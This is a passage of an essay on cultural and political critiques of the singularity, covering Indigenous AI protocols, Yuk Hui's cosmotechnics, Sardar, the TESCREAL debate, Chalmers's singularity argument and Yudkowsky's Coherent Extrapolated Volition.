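If a company applied these ideas to building a chatbot, Kite's approach would start the safety review with the mining of raw materials. Arista's would require several measures of balance and forbid the company to average them into a single score. Pechawis wants programming languages grounded in Cree ideas. But he points out that Indigenous people make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of that of the United States, and could write only a tiny share of the world's AI. Failing that, he would teach Indigenous languages to whichever AIs show an interest, and perhaps invite some of them to ceremonies.

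The four authors expected that turning their concepts into hardware and software would take a long time. Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media scholar and the first-listed author, has since led much of that work. Workshops in Honolulu in 2019 led to a position paper on Indigenous protocol and AI in 2020. It sets out seven guidelines, on subjects such as locality and control over data, and describes a prototype app, Hua Kiʻi, that gives the Hawaiian names of objects a user photographs. Kite's contribution adapts the steps for building a Lakota sweat lodge into a procedure for building a computing device. Lewis now directs a larger research programme, Abundant Intelligences, with the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga. These results are modest compared with the scale of the industry that Lewis and his colleagues criticise. The app uses ordinary image recognition, which suggests that the guidelines affect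 who controls a system and what it is for more than how it works.

Lewis and colleagues criticise the Singularitarians most harshly, seeing in them "striking parallels" to the biases of the people who colonised North America and the Pacific and enslaved millions of Black people. They say that Singularitarians want AI "to benefit their tribe first and foremost". Their only evidence is a description of the group by Ito, another critic, which is too little for an accusation this serious. Yudkowsky, for one, set out the opposite aim in his early principles, though that doesn't disprove the accusation, since colonial officials also claimed to be acting for everyone's good.

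Kinship also offers more guidance on treating machines with respect than on dealing with the danger they might pose. Lewis and colleagues take from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr. the aim of making covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". A covenant depends on the other party's willingness to keep it, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that willingness in a machine much cleverer than its makers. Lewis and colleagues concede that they don't know whether their frameworks can become general guidelines. They do expect strong AI to arrive eventually, so they object to how the Singularitarians think about the machines rather than to the forecast.

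### More than one kind of technology

Singularitarians tend to speak of technology as a single thing that societies have more or less of. Yuk Hui, who studied both computer engineering and philosophy, disputes this in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017). He borrows Immanuel Kant's form of the antinomy, a pair of opposed claims that both look well supported. The thesis is that technology is a human universal, because people everywhere store memories outside their heads and use tools to do the work of their limbs. The antithesis is that technology isn't universal, because each people's cosmology, or picture of how the world is ordered, permits some techniques and discourages others for reasons beyond usefulness. Hui develops the antithesis, arguing that there are many "cosmotechnics", each of them "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities".

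His best illustration is the story of Pao Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, and a good one cuts through tendon and needs one every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years. He no longer looks at the ox with his eyes, but follows the *dao*, the way, and moves the blade through the gaps that are already there. After hearing this, the duke says he has learned how to live.

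Hui reads the story as a lesson about how to live, and notes that the duke doesn't leave wanting a better knife. An engineer could also reasonably read it as a story about reducing wear. In the Chinese tradition as Hui reconstructs it, a tool (*qi*) is complete only in union with the dao, so skill with tools is part of learning to live well. He contrasts this with the modern Western habit of treating everything as a stock of resources waiting to be used, a description he takes from Martin Heidegger.

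Hui treats the singularity as the end point of a single timeline. Once everyone measures technology on one scale, a country can only be ahead or behind, and all countries are heading for the same place. Hui calls this a "homogeneous technological future" and complains that its promoters present it as the only option. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 interview with Noema magazine, he names Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as representatives of the unified global system he opposes, and speaks of a "quintessentially Western singularity". A Chinese victory in the AI race wouldn't satisfy him, because he says a better Chinese algorithm or phone network would only add to the same "mono-technological culture".

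Nathan Gardels, who interviewed Hui, asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, given that its main manifestations so far seemed to be "CRISPR babies and the surveillance state". Hui replied that the task was to find a new framework for what the West calls progress, and that this might not mean more advanced technology. His answer is honest but rather empty, and after the example of the butcher, a reader would like to see one machine that a Daoist engineer would design differently.

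Hui's antinomy about whether technology is universal is easier to settle than he suggests. A chip made in Taiwan works the same way in Texas, so technology is universal in how devices function. But Hui is probably right that people's picture of the world affects which devices they build, for what purpose, and when they decide they have enough. The forecast that machines will surpass humans requires only that devices work the same way everywhere. The claim that every society is headed for the same future also requires societies to make the same choices about technology, and Singularitarians often move from the first claim to the second without argument.

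Hui says that Western countries could force modernisation on Japan and China because their technology allowed them to defeat both. This is awkward for his own argument, because a society that chose a different cosmotechnics now would have to survive neighbours who hadn't, and he doesn't explain how. He does reject the traditionalism of writers such as Aleksandr Dugin, a Russian nationalist philosopher, and thinks modern technology has changed Indigenous ideas of nature so much that there is hardly any way to restore them. He also quotes, with some relish, a French radical's mockery of leftists who seize on "the indigenous" to avoid facing themselves. The mockery doesn't really apply to *Making Kin with the Machines*, which discusses Facebook groups and robot dogs and doesn't call for a return to the past.

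### The future as occupied territory

Ziauddin Sardar, a Pakistani-born British writer and a leading figure in futures studies, made a more political version of the argument before most people had heard of the singularity. Futures studies produces forecasts and scenarios for governments and companies. In *Colonizing the Future*, a 1993 article in the journal *Futures*, Sardar accused his own field of pushing non-Western cultures out of the future. In *Rescuing All Our Futures* (1999), a collection he edited, he described the future as territory that the West already occupied.

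Forecasts can impose one culture's future on others without military force. Forecasters, most of them American or European, extend the trends that matter in their own societies, above all in technology, and publish the result as the future of the world. Ministers elsewhere don't want their countries to fall behind, so they buy the equipment and copy the institutions. The forecast then comes true, partly because they believed it. In these forecasts, the most a poor country can hope for is to become what rich countries already are, and any future that grows out of its own traditions looks like a delay.

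Sardar and Hui want similar things, but a country could accept one argument without the other. Bhutan's mobile phones and hydroelectric dams work like everyone else's, but its government has planned for "gross national happiness" since the 1970s. Bhutan is therefore planning a future with a different stated aim, as Sardar asked, but with little of what Hui calls cosmotechnics. Kurzweil's "years of progress" leave out this difference in aim because they place Bhutan and California at different distances from the same end.

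People can make forecasts for foreigners without colonising them. A scientist in Geneva who warns a fishing village in Bangladesh about rising seas is helping the villagers, and people in Lagos would be worse off if nobody told them that AI was about to change their jobs. A useful test is whether the forecast would still come true if nobody believed it. The sea would rise anyway, but the singularity, if it comes, will depend on investors and governments who spent enormous sums because they expected it. Sardar's argument is strong against forecasts that depend on people believing them, but it has little force against the others.

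### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look inside the West, at one lineage of ideas. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to one of the groups they now attack. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about their 2024 paper, the institute asks how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI. Their answer is a bundle of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

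1. Transhumanism: people should use technology to redesign themselves, for instance to live indefinitely or gain new senses.
2. Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s.
3. Singularitarianism: the singularity will play an essential part in bringing about a technological utopia.
4. Cosmism, in a modern version by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel: people will merge with machines, upload their minds, and eventually re-engineer space and time.
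5. Rationalism: the LessWrong community's effort to improve how people reason.
6. Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can.
7. Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL bundle descends from eugenics through transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton and faded in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine improving people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have left the old prejudices behind. Gebru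 and Torres doubt this, and consider the TESCREAL bundle the leading example of the second wave.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres points out that Julian Huxley, a founder of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites an old email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Nick Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email, but Torres says he never withdrew the claim. Critics also cite a former effective altruist who told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scheme for ranking members that took points away from anyone with an IQ below 120. They also point to early investment in the AI company DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study existential risk.

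Truthdig's quotation from Bostrom is weaker evidence than it looks. It quotes his worry that people of lower intellectual achievement might have more children until humans became "less brainy but more fertile", which he discussed as a type of existential risk. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores have been rising, and that evolution works too slowly for the problem to matter before other developments overtake it. His decision to include the subject among existential risks is still telling.

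The evidence makes a fair case that eugenics is part of transhumanism's history and that some leading transhumanists have continued to rank people by intelligence, as eugenicists did. That matters for the cultural argument because the singularity is supposed to go in only one direction, toward more intelligence. But Gebru and Torres also claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, which is much harder to show. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and Jaiswal notes that the pair don't think everyone who works on AGI shares the worldview. The goal is also older than the bundle. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. The bundle may better explain why certain rich men founded certain companies when they did than why anyone wanted such a machine.

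Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which does not depend on their being right about eugenics. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. Testers can check whether a translation program translates correctly, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a machine for doing anything. The claim is right if it means that no set of tests will cover every use, but too strong if it means that tests are useless, because testers can still check a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons.

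### Who belongs in the bundle

James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher now at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Without defending Silicon Valley, they argued that the acronym groups together people with incompatible beliefs and leaves out left-wing and non-Western transhumanists. The agenda for their podcast appearance, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), includes the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and the search for an alternative.

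Torres's definitions of a TESCREAList support their first point. The Truthdig article defines one first as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle" and elsewhere as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". Seven ideologies allow 128 combinations, counting the empty one. The stricter definition covers the 64 combinations of four or more ideologies. The looser one covers the 120 combinations of two or more, and being "linked" to an idea takes less than endorsing it. Under the looser definition, an Extropian cosmist and a rationalist who gave money to buy malaria nets could both be TESCREALists with no ideology in common.

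Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, offers a more useful account of what these people share. It compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing until someone has to explain American politics to a medieval peasant. Both parties assume that citizens should vote and may criticise their rulers. Similarly, Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, both assume that human minds aren't special and that intelligences descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan thinks the acronym exposes these shared premises well, but Torres mistakenly treats everyone in the conversation as believing all of them.

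Some transhumanists were left-wing. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, British scientists who imagined redesigning human bodies in the 1920s, both became communists. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* treats transhumanism since the early twentieth century as a strand of international political thought with various ideological forms. So Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism has had many kinds of politics, but that doesn't disprove its link with eugenics. Many eugenicists of Haldane's time were on the left, and in *Daedalus* (1923) Haldane himself imagined a society that grows babies outside the womb and selects a small number of superior people to be the parents.

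Their complaint about the non-Western transhumanists is stronger. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian librarian and the founder of the original cosmism, thought that humanity's common task was to raise the dead by scientific means. He got the idea from Orthodox Christianity, not from Galton's eugenics, and the acronym TESCREAL leaves him out because it covers only "modern" cosmism. In India, Sri Aurobindo taught that man is a transitional being and that a higher one will follow, though he expected this to happen through yoga. If the wish to surpass humanity has arisen in several traditions, a history that derives it from Anglo-American eugenics leaves out other cultures.

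### Whose objection is it?

Critics who speak for "other cultures" risk portraying them as uniform. Hui says that Chinese thought is fundamentally relational while Western thought is about substance, but concedes that every generalisation on this scale has exceptions. *Making Kin with the Machines* handles the problem better because it includes a specific scene, a dinner party. Torres is more open to the criticism. Brennan remarks that Torres often appeals to Indigenous wisdom but gives few specifics about what a society based on it would be like, and it is the specifics that people disagree about.

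The term "the West" has the same problem. Lanier, Carrico and two popes have all attacked this picture of the future from within Western culture, and most Americans and Europeans have never been Singularitarians. The singularity is more accurately called the story of one small, rich and well-connected subculture, which if anything makes it odder as a plan for the whole world.

A different objection is that many people outside the West like AI, and surveys often find more enthusiasm for it in Asia than in the United States. The critics should not reply that this only shows how thoroughly the West has colonised those people's idea of the future. Both hostility to AI and enthusiasm for it would then count as evidence for the critics' view, and nothing could prove it wrong. It is also patronising to tell an engineer in Bangalore that her ambitions are really somebody else's.

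The critics' better answer is that wanting AI is different from wanting the singularity. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked its community for recordings to train speech recognition in the Māori language, and volunteers read out about 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster then refused to give the recordings to large technology companies, because it regards itself as their guardian, not their owner. The volunteers plainly welcomed AI, but they also had firm views about who should control it and what it was for. A survey that asked only whether they were excited or nervous would not have revealed those views.

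The remaining objection is that a belief's origins don't show that it is false, which applies most directly to Gebru and Torres. Galton also gave statistics the ideas of correlation and regression, and eugenicists developed much of what followed, but that doesn't make regression any less valid today. An argument from origins can also be used against the critics themselves. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of millenarian cults to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century over determinism and the Christian belief that a golden age will precede Christ's return.

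A belief's origins can still affect how much weight it deserves as evidence. Suppose you give the singularity a 20 per cent chance, then learn that a group of clever people expect it. If they would be twice as likely to expect it in a world where it was coming as in one where it wasn't, your odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or about 33 per cent. Now suppose a historian shows that their upbringing would have led them to expect it either way. Their belief is then no evidence either way, and your estimate should return to 20 per cent. It shouldn't fall further, because the historian has removed a reason to believe in the singularity without giving one against it. The discovery also doesn't affect arguments you can check for yourself, such as whether each improvement in a machine would trigger more than one other.

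Historians can contribute more when the question is about values. Statisticians could keep Galton's regression and drop his breeding programme because they could test the method without the programme. The singularity is harder to separate from the judgement that the future should have more intelligence, because nobody can test that judgement in the same way. Historians can show who first made the judgement and which people they ranked at the bottom. That is a reason to ask the descendants of those people whether they agree with it before treating it as everybody's goal.

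## The Singularitarian case: intelligence matters in every culture

A Singularitarian can agree that people of every culture deserve to be asked about the future and still think the critics have missed the main point. If somebody builds a machine that can design better machines, people in Lagos and Honolulu will have to live with the results, whatever they traditionally believe. Defenders also think that human cultures are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. They have a proposal, at least on paper, for taking everyone's wishes into account.

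### An argument that doesn't mention culture

The most careful version of the forecast comes from a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided I. J. Good's argument into steps, so that anybody who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has four steps, each of which holds only if nothing that Chalmers calls a "defeater" gets in the way:

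1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once they have AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after that.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries here, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because his claim that there will be a singularity unless there are defeaters would be trivially true if the word covered anything that could prevent one.

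For premise 1, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's inner workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain's parts obey physical laws, that people will eventually be able to simulate them, and that the simulation would behave intelligently. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. This second argument is shakier because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out, evolution may almost never produce intelligence. We would still find ourselves on a planet where it did, since the others have no one to observe them. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

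Premise 2 holds if people create AI by a method they can easily improve. Sexual reproduction creates intelligence, but improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so a machine that reached human-level intelligence by learning would probably soon surpass it.

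Premise 3 depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent designer can create a proportionately more intelligent successor. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the forty-ninth step. If the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds proportionality plausible because small differences in ability among humans seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. Turing also had the support of a university, other mathematicians and eventually a wartime government, so it is hard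 to tell how much of the difference came from his intelligence.

Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100. Many people in the AI industry now expect it far sooner, so the timetable isn't the weakest part of his argument.

No premise in Chalmers's argument refers to culture. He also measures intelligence purely by what a system does, so David Golumbia's distinction between intelligence and mind does not refute the conclusion. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it had no mind.

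He also has a version that drops the general idea of intelligence, which should interest anyone who suspects that the idea came from Francis Galton. This version requires an ability, *G*, such that systems with more *G* can create systems with more still. Programming is a candidate. It also requires another ability, *H*, that people care about and that rises when *G* rises far enough. His formula is "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity".

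Rejecting IQ therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in programming ability, but critics can still ask what else would rise with it. Chalmers thinks programming ability is more plausibly connected to scientific ability than to happiness, and he allows that a measure of intelligence might correlate poorly with wisdom. *Pono*, the balance between land and people that Noelani Arista describes, is an *H* that there is little reason to expect from better programming. Chalmers replies to this sort of worry that a brilliant designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself. Even if it had that ability, the designer would still have to choose to use it.

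Some of the commentators feared that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that if these are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in", by giving a system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with. That is enough to rescue the premise. But every culture is a particular one, so someone would have to decide which to build in, and Chalmers's argument doesn't show how to choose.

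Culture also affects the defeaters. Chalmers thinks the most likely ones are motivational: people, or the machines themselves, decide not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the government would not prevent AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Vernor Vinge had reasoned the same way in 1993. But this reasoning depends on a belief about foreigners, which people can change by making treaties with them. The defenders are right that a self-improving machine, once it existed, would affect a fisherman who had never heard of Good, but they haven't shown that its arrival doesn't depend on what people believe, and Chalmers doesn't claim this.

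Chalmers's preferences are less neutral than his premises. He sees four possible places for humans in a world with AI+: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. He favours integration and compares isolation to a "cultural and technological isolationism" in which people ignore progress elsewhere, but an Amish farmer might consider that kind of isolation a good way to live.

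### A very small dot

Eliezer Yudkowsky directs the charge of parochialism back at the critics. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he claims that evolution forces all humans to have nearly the same mental machinery.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from complex adaptations, such as the eye or the capacity for fear, which need many genes working together. A gene that helps only when five others are present has little advantage until those others are common. If one individual in ten carries each of the six genes, and the genes are independent, only one in a million has the full set, and sexual reproduction breaks it up in the next generation. So a species can't contain a minority with a complex mental adaptation that the rest lack. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes. He concludes that people otherwise differ in small ways, that even a genius like Einstein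 and a village idiot have brains built to almost the same plan, and that we are all "very nearly clones".

Yudkowsky finds support in the work of the anthropologist Donald Brown. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, Brown (2004) defines universals as features found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, and says researchers have identified hundreds. Yudkowsky's examples include jokes, promises, stories and sexual jealousy. An anthropologist who visits a new tribe records the particular tales people tell, but doesn't think it worth reporting that they tell tales.

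*Mind design space is wide*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, places all the humans who have ever lived inside one tiny dot on a map of every possible mind. It warns readers against picturing AIs as a weird tribe across the river with peculiar customs. Members of such a tribe would at least recognise a smile, while an AI might have no emotions to express. Yudkowsky thinks the only truly alien intelligence we have met is natural selection, which designs complicated things without joy or anger. On this view, a critic who thinks the great divide runs between Western and Chinese ideas of technology has mistaken a small difference among humans for a large one.

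Bostrom makes a parallel claim about values. In *Transhumanist Values*, an essay from the early 2000s, he argues that the thoughts, feelings and activities open to humans are probably a tiny part of what is possible. Just as a chimpanzee can't appreciate philosophy, we may be unable to appreciate what a posthuman, a being with capacities far beyond ours, would find worthwhile. He borrows a definition from the philosopher David Lewis, under which something is a value for you if you would want to want it once you knew it perfectly and were thinking as clearly as possible. Some posthuman goods could then already be among your values, even though you have never heard of them. Bostrom thinks that helping humans may include helping them reach ideals that their present biology rules out, but he doesn't conclude that posthumans matter more than humans.

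Bostrom's argument is ingenious, but it gives no special support to technology. A Buddhist can say that anyone perfectly acquainted with enlightenment would want it, and a Christian can say the same of heaven. All three ask the listener to defer to a better-informed self whom nobody can consult. At most, Bostrom shows that we shouldn't treat our present tastes as the limit of what is good, which most of the religions he would compete with have long taught.

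Yudkowsky's biology has also had critics in his own community. Some readers replied that selection can maintain several variants in a population, for example when a trait is advantageous only while it is rare. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a 2010 post, Kaj Sotala reported Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that minor adaptations can spread quickly through populations and have powerful effects. Cochran and Harpending agree with Yudkowsky that there has probably been too little time for new complex adaptations. In *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990), the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had granted that each person has a unique combination of genes and differs from others in tens of thousands of ways, but argued that evolution explains both this variety and a shared human nature.

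Yudkowsky disagrees with eugenicists about how much people differ. They ranked people and thought the differences enormous, while he says that Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same brain. His view doesn't clear the rest of the movement of the link to eugenics that some critics draw, but it does count against treating everyone in it as an heir of Galton.

The genetic argument runs into trouble when anyone uses it to play down cultural difference. A reader asked whether the principle also covered ideas, and Yudkowsky said it did not, because people can change many parts of an artefact or a "meme" at once. That seems right, and it is a large concession. Evolution can't easily produce two kinds of human brain, but people with the same kind of brain have produced both monasteries and stock exchanges. Another reader objected that human variation still looks enormous from a human perspective,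 however alike humans may be within the whole space of minds, and that what people share can't settle their disagreements.

The size of the dot doesn't measure how much the differences inside it matter, either. Lima and Lagos are practically in the same place on a map of the galaxy, but they are far apart for anyone travelling between them. The map is useful as a warning against assuming that a machine will care about fairness, get bored or keep a promise just because every human society has people who do. That warning applies to making covenants with machines, which Lewis and colleagues recommend. It applies much less to Keith Goulet, who attached a proviso to calling an AI a younger relative.

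The map also leaves out probability. According to Arbital's page, a claim about all possible minds is much more dubious than a claim that at least one such mind exists, but defenders sometimes forget that this applies to their own claims. Even if some possible mind would be lethally indifferent to us, the next one built may not be. Engineers train current systems on vast amounts of human writing rather than picking minds from the map at random. This training may put those systems closer to the dot in some respects, and it makes whose writing they use more important.

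Thinking about possible minds can make people more generous. Yudkowsky wonders whether future people will be horrified that we kept chimpanzees in cages. But it can also make actual people seem negligible. It probably widens attention when people ask who might count morally and narrows it when they ask whose wishes to follow, because humans seem to share a single set of wishes when compared with all possible minds.

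### What humanity would want

The movement's most serious attempt to deal with disagreement is Yudkowsky's answer to the question of whose wishes a superintelligence should follow. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, and act on that. He meant this as a starting point from which humanity could choose something else, including no AI at all, rather than as a description of the ideal society.

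He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but in an obvious sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's "volition". For one diamond the step is trivial. For the future of the species, the machine would have to model people's minds and change four things about them:

- It would suppose that they knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
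- It would suppose that they thought faster. Someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week, see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- It would suppose that they were more the people they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, his volition doesn't include the murder.
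- It would suppose that they had grown up further together, since people change one another's minds, and somebody who had reflected alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide.

The machine would then have to judge how far to trust the result, and Yudkowsky uses three measures for this. "Spread" is how unpredictable your extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, as when you would resent both having a banana and not having one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person you are today.

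Coherence is strong agreement among many people whose wishes have little spread or muddle, without strong disagreement from others. It differs from a majority vote because a firm, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted "no" to count for more than "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That would be a poor reason to fill everybody's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

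If people's wishes don't converge, the machine should not guess but leave the options open where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made. If the whole calculation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Yudkowsky writes that one possible answer is "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want'." He would let programmers try a few reasonable definitions of wanting, but thought that anyone who needed more than three attempts was incompetent. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3).

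### Why the programmers get no extra vote

Yudkowsky considered AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else. He distrusted every plan for them to write down a few great moral principles, because nobody proposing one had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. For example, a programmer in 1800 might have written principles that protected slavery forever.

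To test his own plan, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give him, an atheist American Jew, to stop him ruining the future of Islam. He wouldn't follow advice to obey the Qur'an, and might accept only advice that they would be willing to take from him. So each side advises the other not to trust its present self and to include all of humanity in the calculation. The thought experiment resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

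This is a substantive answer to the charge that Singularitarians want AI to serve their own tribe, and critics seldom engage with it. But it assumes that the imaginary terrorists already accept that their deepest convictions might be mistaken and that better-informed human judgement is the way to find out. A believer who thinks that God has settled the matter doesn't accept this. Yudkowsky replies that if a scripture is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would discover that. The believer can reasonably answer that this treats human opinion as the test of revelation, which was the point in dispute.

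Something similar happens to Fred, who comes from a hunter-gatherer people on the Islets of Langerhans (in reality, clusters of cells in the pancreas). Fred expresses his hope of outgrowing hatred as a wish to become "a celestial being of pure energy". Yudkowsky has the extrapolation discard the celestial being as a myth and keep the wish not to hate. This works for Fred, but it would work less well for a Māori woman who looks after the Whanganui River because it is her ancestor. If the machine treats her belief about the river as a factual mistake, it may also weaken her duty to look after it. If the machine leaves the belief alone, somebody has decided that it isn't the kind of belief that more knowledge corrects. Yudkowsky gives her some protection, because he wants each person's wishes extrapolated as that person would wish. But the programmers still have to define the first round of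 extrapolation, and he admits that their choice could greatly affect the result.

He also considered giving each individual their own wish. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but an individual procedure couldn't later hand power to the collective. Any mistake in the rules between individuals would also be permanent. He worried about infants too, since six-month-olds have no wish to become adults. One libertarian correspondent remained uncomfortable that a majority might coerce him. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had promised moral caution would be comfortable, and that choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf would also be an imposition.

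### Would wishes converge?

Yudkowsky was hopeful partly because some disagreements rest on errors of fact and would disappear if people knew more, and others come from impulses that people would rather not have. His most original reason is that opposing hatreds cancel out, as with Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis. Goodwill like that of Gandhi and Martin Luther King adds up instead, because it extends to everyone.

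The cancelling works only if the two sides are about equal. Suppose each person has one vote for the good of their own group and one against the other group. With two groups of equal size, the votes for and against each group sum to zero, and a handful of Gandhis can make both totals positive. But if one group has 80 per cent of the people, the smaller group's total is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. More than 37.5 per cent of the larger group, or 30 per cent of the whole population, would have to be Gandhis who wished the smaller group well before that total turned positive. This isn't a prediction, because extrapolation is supposed to soften the haters first. But the smallest peoples, whose futures the critics are most worried about, would need the largest share of outsiders to wish them well.

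Yudkowsky saw a version of the danger. He considered a case in which only a fifth of humanity cares about being kind, even after extrapolation, and the rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, or to exclude the kind fifth from the next round. He called this "a real possibility" but declined to forbid it. He guessed that humanity would eventually adopt a bill of rights, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. The remaining safeguard was an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could stop the machine before it was set irrevocably in motion, but they couldn't steer it.

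His rule that "no" should count for more than "yes" would protect minorities better than any of this. But he moved the rule out of the core design when he revised the essay, two days after first writing it. He had come to think the rule was a feature of a pleasant place to live, and that requiring so much agreement at the start could leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. That is a respectable reason, but the change leaves minorities depending on a majority's extrapolated kindness.

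An old philosophical dispute bears on whether the kindness would be there. Chalmers describes it as a dispute between David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could want anything at all, and Immanuel Kant, who thought some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, greater intelligence might make both humans and machines more moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume, as do most people who worry about dangerous AI, since Kant's view would give them less reason to worry. A Humean can still expect human values to converge, but only because they happen to start out similar. That expectation depends heavily on psychological unity, which Yudkowsky admitted doesn't extend to ideas.

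Some convergence seems likely, since nearly everyone, on reflection, would prefer not to starve. Agreement is less likely on how to weigh an exam result against a sociable temper, or a reservoir against a village, because people can know all the facts and still choose differently. Extrapolation could even increase their disagreement. If one woman wishes she were more devout and her sister wishes she were less so, making each "more the person she wished she were" widens the gap, and Yudkowsky accepts that this step can increase spread as well as reduce it. Since 2025, pluralist AI researchers have directly challenged the assumption of convergence. Yudkowsky's design partly answers their criticism because it is supposed to stop if there is no agreement, but a plan that stops whenever people deeply disagree provides no guidance on how to live with the disagreement.

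Yudkowsky discouraged speculation about what humanity's extrapolated volition would want. He thought such arguments were fun but useless until somebody had solved the technical problem of making a machine pursue any chosen goal. On the mailing list he shared with colleagues, he charged people to speculate: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a free pass until the singularity. The money went to his institute, and anyone pointing out a problem was exempt. The fees were a joke with a serious purpose, but they discouraged discussion of a subject that humanities scholars are trained to study.

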